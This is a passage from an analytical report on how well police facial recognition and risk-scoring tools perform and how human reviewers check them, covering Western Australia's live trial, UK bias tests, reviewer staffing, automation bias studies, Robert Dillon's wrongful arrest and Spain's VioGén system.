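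### Western Australia's 292 alerts

Western Australia's police tested live facial recognition in 100 deployments at 43 locations from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The force puts the error rate at 0.00065%, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy".

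That percentage divides the 9 errors by all the faces, so it measures how unlikely a passer-by is to trigger a false alert. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. That share is 9 out of 292, or 3.1%, which is nearly 5,000 times as high as the first percentage.

The 3.1% also depends on the base rate, which is how often wanted people walk past. The 283 correct alerts amount to about one for every 4,900 faces. Suppose instead that only one wanted person walked past per 100,000 faces, and that the system always flagged that person and wrongly flagged others as often as before. Each 100,000 faces would then produce one correct alert and an average of 0.65 false ones, so about 39% of alerts (0.65 / 1.65) would be false. Officers would have far more reason to doubt each alert, even though the software was no less accurate.

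These estimates rest on very few errors. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that after three months the police had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, 8 of them incorrect. The errors were about 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts. Under the same supposition, 47% of alerts would have been false. That hypothetical share fell to 39% because the rest of the trial added only one more false alert. A standard 95% interval for nine false alerts runs from about 4 to 17, which puts the share between 23% and 55%.

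Police partly choose the base rate, because they choose the place and the watchlist. In Western Australia, just over half the correct alerts were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then "engaged with". Adding such people to the list makes a larger share of alerts correct without improving the software. A longer list also makes each passer-by more likely to resemble someone on it. The length of the Western Australian list is unclear, because Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts it at about 4,000 people and AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* puts it at 8,000.

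The totals leave out the wanted people the cameras missed, because this system too deletes every face that raises no alert. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* identifies the software as NEC's NeoFace. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a British test of that product line, found that it recognised 89% of listed people at its default threshold. If it did as well in Perth, police missed about 35 people. The force describes its own threshold only as "conservative", and police would have missed more people if it was stricter than the default.

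The totals also give little information about the nine people wrongly flagged. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), Police Commissioner Col Blanch said that none of them was arrested or complained, and that each case ended in a conversation and some questions. The force's summary omits how long these stops lasted and whether the nine came disproportionately from one group. Their backgrounds matter because Aboriginal people in the state have raised concerns about bias in the technology.

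Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia told reporters that the real error rate would be known only after the 122 people arrested had been to court. He is right that dividing the number of errors by the number of faces scanned makes the system look better, but an acquittal doesn't show that the camera picked out the wrong person. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre asked whether it is proportionate to scan more than a million faces at all, which can't be determined from an error rate.

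An officer of at least superintendent rank had to approve each deployment. The force's published list of what that officer must consider includes the location and the categories of people sought, but not the threshold.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Error rates also differ greatly between groups, which overall rates do not show. These results come from the Corsight test, which used an unusually long watchlist of 180,000 photographs. The false-alert columns show the percentage of passes that triggered a false alert.

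| Threshold | Listed people missed | Women | Men | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 16.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 55 | 10.7% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.71 | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| 45 | 6.2% | 1.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.52 | 0.12 | 5.02 |

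The differences are statistically significant at 50 and below, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. They are not significant at 55, but only three volunteers caused all seven false alerts at that setting, so the test had little chance of detecting a real difference. Mansfield found a similar pattern in NeoFace, which produced no false alerts at 0.64 or above and significantly more for black volunteers at 0.58 and 0.56.

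At a threshold of 50, the National Physical Laboratory considers the Corsight software equitable with 1,800 photographs on the watchlist but not with 18,000. Police guidance suggests a rate below one false alert per 1,000 people, and the rate for black women would exceed this only with the longer list. Their risk relative to other groups is the same with either list. The standard therefore limits how many people a disparity affects without requiring the disparity to be removed.

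The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software used on the Police National Database to search custody photographs, the kind of search that led to Choudhury's arrest. The first number in each cell is the percentage of searches that returned somebody else when the person sought was not in the database. The second is the percentage that failed to return the right person when that person was in it.

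| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0 / 8.1 | 0.2 / 2.6 | 2.7 / 1.0 | 13.1 / 0.5 | 32.6 / 0.2 |
| Asian women | 0.0 / 3.1 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 3.0 / 0.8 | 20.9 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 0.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 5.3 / 0.4 | 15.8 / 0.0 | 38.6 / 0.0 |
| Black women | 0.0 / 9.9 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 0.6 | 38.5 / 0.5 | 71.6 / 0.3 |
| Black men | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 4.7 | 0.4 / 1.1 | 6.2 / 0.5 | 26.8 / 0.1 |
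| White women | 0.0 / 7.9 | 0.0 / 3.2 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 3.2 / 1.1 | 14.9 / 0.5 |
| White men | 0.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 0.7 | 8.4 / 0.2 |

The Home Office has acknowledged a 5.5% false-positive rate for black faces. That figure is for a threshold of 0.80, and it combines a rate of 9.9% for black women with 0.4% for black men. The people harmed are those already in the database who are wrongly matched. Most are from the same group as the person in the picture, so a search for a black woman mainly puts other black women under suspicion.

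The volunteers' photographs were much clearer than most CCTV images. The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, so at the same threshold and image quality, real searches should return more false matches.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the change the following month after forces lobbied against it.

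The 56% and 14% figures measure how much the software returns, so they don't show how useful the lost matches would have been to the forces. If the pictures had been as clear as the laboratory's, most of the lost matches would probably have been wrong, because raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7% of the correct ones. But with blurred CCTV, correct matches also score low, so the police may have lost many good leads. They could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many led to the right person.

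The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the police responded to the published test by reissuing training and guidance so that reviewers would keep the bias out of investigations. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, objected that the system had gone into use without adequate safeguards and that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". As of November 2025, two months before Choudhury's arrest, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

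Better software can make the threshold easier to choose. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) tested the replacement on the same photographs. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no incorrect match scored above 3,051, so any threshold in between gave no errors for any group. That gap may shrink or disappear with poor pictures and a larger database. The Home Office's *Summary* says the recommended settings will draw on these results and other evidence. It leaves later changes to the police "as a matter of operational policy", the same arrangement under which the chiefs reversed their decision in 2024.

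### From alerts to staff

The alert threshold also determines how much work reviewers have. The average number of teams busy at any moment is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the minutes each check takes, divided by 60.

In the earlier street example, 4,750 people pass each hour, one of them wanted, and the watchlist has 18,000 people on it. The Corsight results imply about 1.7 alerts an hour at a threshold of 55 and about 6.7 at 45. Assuming that each alert occupies a team of two officers for ten minutes, including the walk, the conversation and the note afterwards, an average of 0.29 teams would be busy at the higher threshold and 1.11 at the lower one. A force should time its own checks to replace this assumption.

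Rounding up to one team and two teams would not be enough, because alerts arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. A live alert also cannot wait in a queue, because the person walks away. The Erlang loss formula, which telephone engineers developed for calls that arrived when every line was busy, gives the share of alerts that arrive when no team is free. With one team, this share is a / (1 + a), where a is the average number of busy teams. With c teams, it is (a^c / c!) divided by the sum of a^k / k! for k from 0 to c.

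| Threshold | Alerts per hour | Lost with 1 team | With 2 teams | With 3 teams | With 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.7 | 22% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 45 | 6.7 | 53% | 23% | 8% | 2% |

To lose fewer than 5% of alerts, the police need two teams at a threshold of 55 and four at 45. If they lower the threshold but keep a single team, they will find fewer wanted people, about 0.44 an hour instead of 0.69, because the team is so often busy checking people who aren't wanted. They could avoid some of these checks by dismissing weak alerts on screen, but that also takes time and judgement.

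Correct alerts can take even longer to handle than false ones, so a staffing plan that counts only screen time will greatly underestimate the officers needed. In a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, officers made one arrest every 35 minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. If each arrest took a pair of officers away for two hours, on average more than three pairs would be away at any time. Blanch, the Western Australian commissioner, told AAP that his officers had "run out of arrest vans very quickly".

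Searches of stored photographs can wait in a queue, so when there are too few reviewers, checks are delayed or rushed. At 25,000 searches a month, the council's higher threshold would leave about 3,500 with possible matches to check, and the lower one about 14,000. A team with enough time to spend 20 minutes on each of the 3,500 would have five minutes for each of the 14,000. If the time per check falls whenever the number of matches rises, managers should suspect that reviewers are approving matches they have barely examined.

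### Why people miss what they rarely see

At stricter thresholds, officers spend most of their time waiting for alerts. Deployments in Western Australia averaged about three alerts each. A British government register, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a threshold of 0.64 for every session at the port of Holyhead. In the longest single-day session, which lasted nearly six hours, the cameras detected 2,214 faces and the system raised one alert.

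Airport security has the same problem, because almost no bags contain a weapon. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that roughly imitated X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses were hasty key presses, and showed that the increase in misses largely vanished when people could correct their last answer. The increase still appeared in later experiments that allowed corrections but used more realistic bags, and Wolfe's group also found it in newly trained American airport screeners. Haste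 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Officers checking live alerts rarely see a false one. In Western Australia, 97% of alerts were correct. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police counted one false alert, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Officers there had almost no practice at recognising errors and good reason to expect the next alert to be correct. A higher threshold reduces the number of false alerts but may make officers more likely to miss those that remain. Evidence from face-matching studies is mixed. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found in 2014 that people overlooked mismatched pairs of faces more often when these were rare, but an earlier study by Markus Bindemann and colleagues found no such effect.

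Airports respond by using software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was a test, whether or not they spotted it. Screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and managers can measure how many test images they catch. In Wolfe's experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people better at finding rare ones afterwards. But a high score on test images shows only that screeners can find the kinds of threat in the image library, and they may learn to recognise the particular pictures.

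Police could do the same with photographs of consenting volunteers. If police in Western Australia had mixed 30 known mismatches into their 292 alerts, the share of wrong alerts would have risen from 3% to 12%, and the force would have had a rough measure of how many mismatches its officers catch. The software would have to reveal each test before an officer approached anyone, and the staffing calculation would have to include the extra checks.

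## Designing the check a person makes on the machine's output

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time can make a system less accurate. A reviewer who rejects some of the machine's wrong outputs will also reject some of its right ones, and whether the check helps depends on how many of each they reject.

### When a check adds errors

Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer catches a share d of those errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

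final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors. If the reviewer also overturns 2% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 6.8%. If the reviewer overturns 6% of them, the rate is 10.4%, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without the review.

The check lowers the error rate only when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the machine's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w is the share of its correct outputs that the person makes wrong. This condition is harder to meet as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to make wrong.

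| Machine's error rate | Highest w at which the check still helps, if d = 50% | The same, if d = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

In Western Australia, 9 of 292 live alerts were wrong. If officers had caught half of those nine, their check would still have added more errors than it removed if they had wrongly dismissed five of the 283 correct alerts.

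That comparison treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are. If acting on a wrong match does five times as much harm as discarding a right one, a reviewer who catches half the errors of the machine with the 10% error rate can overturn up to 28% of its correct matches and still do more good than harm. For a call handler who might downgrade a real cardiac arrest, overturning a correct alert does more harm than accepting a wrong one. A design team therefore has to decide which error the check is meant to prevent before it designs the screens.

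The formula covers only the outputs a reviewer sees, so it leaves out the wanted people who trigger no alert.

### Judging a face after seeing the answer

Psychologists have measured how the machine's answer affects d and w. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of twelve difficult face pairs. For each pair, the volunteers rated on a seven-step scale how sure they were that the pictures showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The researchers gave every pair one label in half of the booklets and the opposite label in the other half, so the labels carried no information.

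| Label | Different people accepted as the same | Same person correctly accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, because a volunteer who leans towards "same" accepts more true matches along with more false ones. To find out what had changed, Howard and colleagues separated sensitivity from the criterion, which a simple error count combines. Sensitivity is how well someone tells matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion is how alike two faces must look before that person calls them the same. The labels left sensitivity about the same but shifted the criterion by a full step in the middle of the scale, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". The effect was just as large when the label supposedly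 came from a human, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than said they distrusted a computer's.

Volunteers who were told "same" caught 75% of the false matches and overturned 28% of the true ones. By the formula, if they reviewed a machine that was wrong in 10% of its matches, they would raise the error rate to about 28%, or to about 29% with no label. The pairs were deliberately hard and the volunteers had no training, so nobody should expect a police operator to do this badly. But the label caused far fewer errors than the difficulty of comparing strangers' faces, which would remain even if a design removed the bias.

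A fairer test uses an algorithm that is usually right. In 2023, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock published five such experiments, using simulated systems that were over 90% accurate. People who saw the system's decision did better than people working alone, but worse than the system by itself. They let many of its errors through and overruled many of its correct answers.

Other experiments have found the same bias. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had already found that people followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger effect when the faces wore masks, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people also relied more on the machine when they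 were in a hurry. An officer with two minutes to check a partly hidden face is therefore working under two conditions that make people rely more on the machine.

Hiding the algorithm's answer also has a drawback, because people working alone can overlook rare mismatches. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that seeing the algorithm's decision helped people spot them, though it could also bias their judgments.

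### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

The operator of a custody-photograph search faces a list of lookalikes instead of a single pair. White, Dunn and colleagues reproduced this task with real Australian passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Commercial software searched more than a million of them for each applicant's face and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

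Passport staff who check such lists in their daily work got 48.1% right, and untrained students and members of the public got 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when someone suspects fraud, got 69.1%. In a benchmark test, the software had put the right person among its top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues suggest halving such scores to estimate the combined accuracy of the software and an ordinary operator, at least under conditions like theirs, with photographs often taken many years apart.

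The examiners made 20% fewer misidentifications than the other groups but missed the right person just as often. A check needs this kind of improvement, which catches more false matches without rejecting more true ones. It is unclear whether training produced it, because people who are naturally good at faces may have been more likely to stay in the job. Years of service made no difference in any group of staff, and individual passport officers ranged from 20% to 85% correct. An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found that officers comparing a photograph with a live person accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, again regardless of experience. An agency that wants good reviewers has to test them, because a long career in the passport office or the police is a poor predictor of accuracy.

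The order of the list also affects people's judgment. In 2011 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave working fingerprint examiners lists of candidates from a search system and secretly moved the true match up or down. The examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. A face search could avoid this by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores. The operator would then have to look carefully at all of them, which takes longer.

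### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

A single figure for d can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a machine is wrong about 10% of the people in each of two groups, and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors about one group and 30% of the errors about the other. The reviewer catches half the errors on average, but 3% of the first group and 7% of the second are still left with a wrong output, even though the machine's error rate is the same for both.

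Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call the behaviour behind such a gap selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype and discount it otherwise. In their first two experiments, members of the public judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. Participants did not follow an algorithm more than they followed a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

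The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands and did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become wary after a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to single out parents for investigation over childcare benefits. That explanation is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. Their results show selective adherence among citizens but do not establish how common it is among officials.

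Police officers did follow advice selectively in a Dutch experiment, although it concerned their professional judgement, not ethnicity. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. This helps when the officer is right and the machine is wrong, but it makes the officer more certain of a mistake when both make the same one.

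The largest of these studies is about hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the EU's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

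The warning made no visible difference, as participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the generic model they discriminated against women, and with the fair model the gender gap disappeared but a nationality bias remained. Yet even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and so earned less than if they had always followed its advice. Reviewers can therefore ignore much of a model's correct advice and still be influenced by its bias.

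Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow a machine, and conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. Their statistics support only part of that, because personal preferences influenced the choices by the same amount with the fair model, the generic model or no model. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations also give decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

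The most relevant experiments on risk scores are by Ben Green, whose objections to oversight rules appeared earlier, and Yiling Chen. In 2019 they asked online participants to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Seeing the score also led them to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. These results may not hold for judges, but real agencies have records of how their staff override such tools.

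### Which changes to the check reduce errors

Designers have tried to improve the check by changing what reviewers see and when they see it. Most of these changes make reviewers rely less on the machine, but fewer make the final decisions more accurate.

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the output. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so both d and w in the formula went up. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a judgement first did not make the task take longer.

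Judging first works better if the reviewer does not have to settle any disagreement with the machine alone. Howard and colleagues suggest that an examiner and an algorithm could each decide separately, with a third party combining the results. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that combining one trained examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm they tested gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. In a face search, the operator cannot judge candidates before the software finds them, but can first write down what is visible in the suspect's picture, such as a scar, a beard or the apparent age. These notes make it harder to explain away a difference once a plausible face is on the screen.

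Explanations often fail to help people judge an AI's answer. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Selten and colleagues found that they had no effect on police officers' trust. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest that explanations fail when they don't make the answer easier to check. In their experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI when people were solving a hard maze and the explanation made the answer easy to check. By this reasoning, a coloured map of the facial features that produced a match is of little use, because checking it means comparing the faces again. The date of the custody photograph and the suspect's home town would be more useful, because an investigator can check them with one phone call.

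In experiments by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020), displaying the machine's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. They explained that people need knowledge the machine lacks in order to correct it. Learning that the machine is unsure does not by itself give a person a better answer.

Forced pauses reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it and some had to decide before seeing it. All three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received it at once with an explanation. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit went mostly to people who already enjoy effortful thinking.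 In a control room, where a delay can be fatal, a designer could reserve forced pauses for decisions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait, such as sending a name to another force for arrest.

Reviewers' own prejudices need a different remedy. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias. Such a test is easy to add, but it leaves most of the bias in place.

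The strongest argument is for adding a second reviewer who does not know the first one's answer. If police act only when both reviewers accept a match, and each independently catches half of the false ones, then a quarter of the false matches get through instead of half. But either reviewer can also reject a correct match. If 10% of the machine's matches are false and each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones (w), adding the second reviewer lowers the final error rate from 6.8% to 6.1%. If w is 6%, it raises the rate from 10.4% to 13.0%. A second reviewer is therefore worth having when a false match does much more harm than a lost one, as before an arrest, but makes matters worse when the harms are equal and the reviewers are hasty.

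The arithmetic holds only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, but in practice they find the same lookalikes convincing. They will agree even more if the second knows what the first decided. The British search has this flaw, because an investigator who receives a match knows that the operator has accepted it. Removing the operator's name or comments would not help, since receiving the match is enough to reveal the decision. The second reviewer would also need to receive some rejected pairs, mixed in at random, which adds to the work. Some evidence suggests that the extra work would be worthwhile. *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a follow-up to the passport study, found that combining several people's separate decisions improved accuracy more than picking high scorers on screening tests did.

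### A line-up built around a match

Police in the United States often add a different kind of second opinion by showing a witness the matched person's photograph. This helped put Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, in jail for a crime in a city he says he had never visited. This account comes from the complaint that opened his lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), whose allegations no court had tested when the suit began. The city told reporters that it does not comment on pending litigation, according to Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

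In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Fort Myers, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer photographed the restaurant's security footage with his phone as it played on a computer screen. In the pictures the man's face was blurred, turned away and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of the man through a database of over 38 million images, including driving licence photographs. He reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features".

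The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied everything, said he had never been to the city, and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer then had a colleague show six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed them to the girl. The manager had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

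Two days later, a search of licence-plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The warrant application included the 93% match and the manager's choice. According to the ACLU of Florida, the application left out the plate search, the distance, the denial, the scar, the poor picture quality and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and had to pledge his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

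The 93% is a similarity score, so it does not mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told CBS News that such software "does not and cannot produce matches", only a list of possible leads.

The software and the manager both picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the restaurant, so the manager's choice did not independently confirm the match, though a judge might understandably have thought it did. The software had selected Dillon for that resemblance from millions of people. The other five photographs showed people chosen because they looked like Dillon, so they probably looked less like the culprit than he did. Even an honest witness would tend to pick him, whether or not he was guilty.

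An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks out the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. If police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his looks, such as his car being outside, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 86%. If police found the innocent man through a face search, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. A pick is then only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 55%. An officer who treats the second line-up like the first will be badly overconfident. The witness's certainty doesn't help, because an innocent man who closely resembles the culprit will look familiar.

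The ACLU of Florida goes a little further, arguing that such a choice "merely repeats" the match. That is true if the witness remembers only what the camera recorded, but a witness who remembers something else, such as a scar that the blurred footage does not show, could add information. Police could also make the line-up fairer by filling it with other lookalikes from the same search, so that an innocent suspect no longer stands out. Witnesses would find that line-up harder, and more of them might pick nobody.

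Dillon's case is not isolated. According to the ACLU of Florida, more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches involved a witness who picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes another Jacksonville case, in which the sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen car after an "85 percent match". His time cards showed that he had been at work, 400 miles away. Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up for the witness and the witness's brother. The sheriff's office said it was incorrect to assume that facial recognition had decided the matter. The sheriff had earlier said of Dillon's case that he would throw out any officer who brought him only a face match as grounds for arrest.

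### Evidence that stands without the match

The department that investigated Dillon, like British forces, already had a rule that a match is only a lead. The officer could claim to have obeyed it because he had a match and a witness. The rule lacks a test for which evidence counts as additional to the match.

According to probability theory, each new piece of evidence should change an investigator's confidence only by what it adds to the evidence already in the file. The investigator can test this by asking whether the new piece would be equally strong if the suspect's name had come from an anonymous caller who had never seen the pictures. A payment record that puts Dillon in the restaurant would pass, because it would be equally incriminating however police got his name. The line-up fails, because it would have been much stronger evidence against a man who had not been selected for his face.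 An officer's own comparison of the two pictures fails for the same reason.

An agency can therefore adopt a written rule that, before an arrest, a supervisor sets aside the match and every item in the file whose value depends on it. The remaining evidence must justify the arrest by itself. In Dillon's file, that would have left nothing against him and several facts in his favour. None of those facts was conclusive, as he could have travelled in somebody else's car, but they were reasons to ask the restaurant for its payment records or older footage of its regular customer. Choudhury's arrest would also have failed the test. Detroit and Indiana have adopted part of the rule and forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

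Under this rule, police will have to leave some guilty people alone while they look for more evidence, and sometimes they will find none, because some correct matches have nothing else to support them. A match made by very accurate software from a clear photograph could reasonably count as evidence in its own right if the investigator knew how often matches from pictures of that quality, in a database of that size, turn out to be wrong. The officer who received the figure of 93% did not know this and had no way to work it out.

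A social worker who checks a high risk score by rereading the case history that produced it can, at best, confirm that the model calculated the score correctly. Visiting the family can reveal something that was never in the records.

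## Giving the reviewer the knowledge, time and authority to disagree

The visit helps only if the social worker has time to make it and the authority to act on what they find. An agency can easily count how often its reviewers override a tool, but the count does not show whether they had enough time and authority, or whether their overrides were right. The best-known such count comes from Spain.

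### How VioGén rates a woman's risk

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her in their flat outside Madrid. At the police station an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions about the marriage, and a program called VioGén rated her risk of another attack as low. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. The New York Times reported her case in an investigation that The Star republished.

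Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The officer asks the woman questions such as whether her partner used a weapon, whether his threats have escalated in the last six months, and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer can also consult witnesses and police records. A formula gives more weight to the answers that past cases have linked to repeated violence, and rates her risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

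The band largely determines what the police do next. Women in the lowest bands mainly get follow-up calls, while a woman at extreme risk gets a 24-hour guard. Police contact a woman at medium risk again within 30 days and a woman at high risk within a week, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025). An officer who thinks the danger is greater can raise the band. But a 2014 study, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), found that officers kept VioGén's result in 95% of cases. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade after that study.

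Courts also see VioGén's risk rating. In 2016 the system rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. She went to court the next day with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police assessment, but relied partly on the same score.

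### Why the killings are a poor test

The New York Times reviewed reports by a Spanish judicial agency, published between 2010 and 2022, that gave the risk scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, and the ministry has refused to release their scores.

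The two lower bands included 56% of the women who were killed, but about 83% of all women with active cases. If that 83% share held throughout the period, women in the higher bands were killed at nearly four times the rate of women in the lower ones. The ratings therefore seem to have carried some information about who was in danger.

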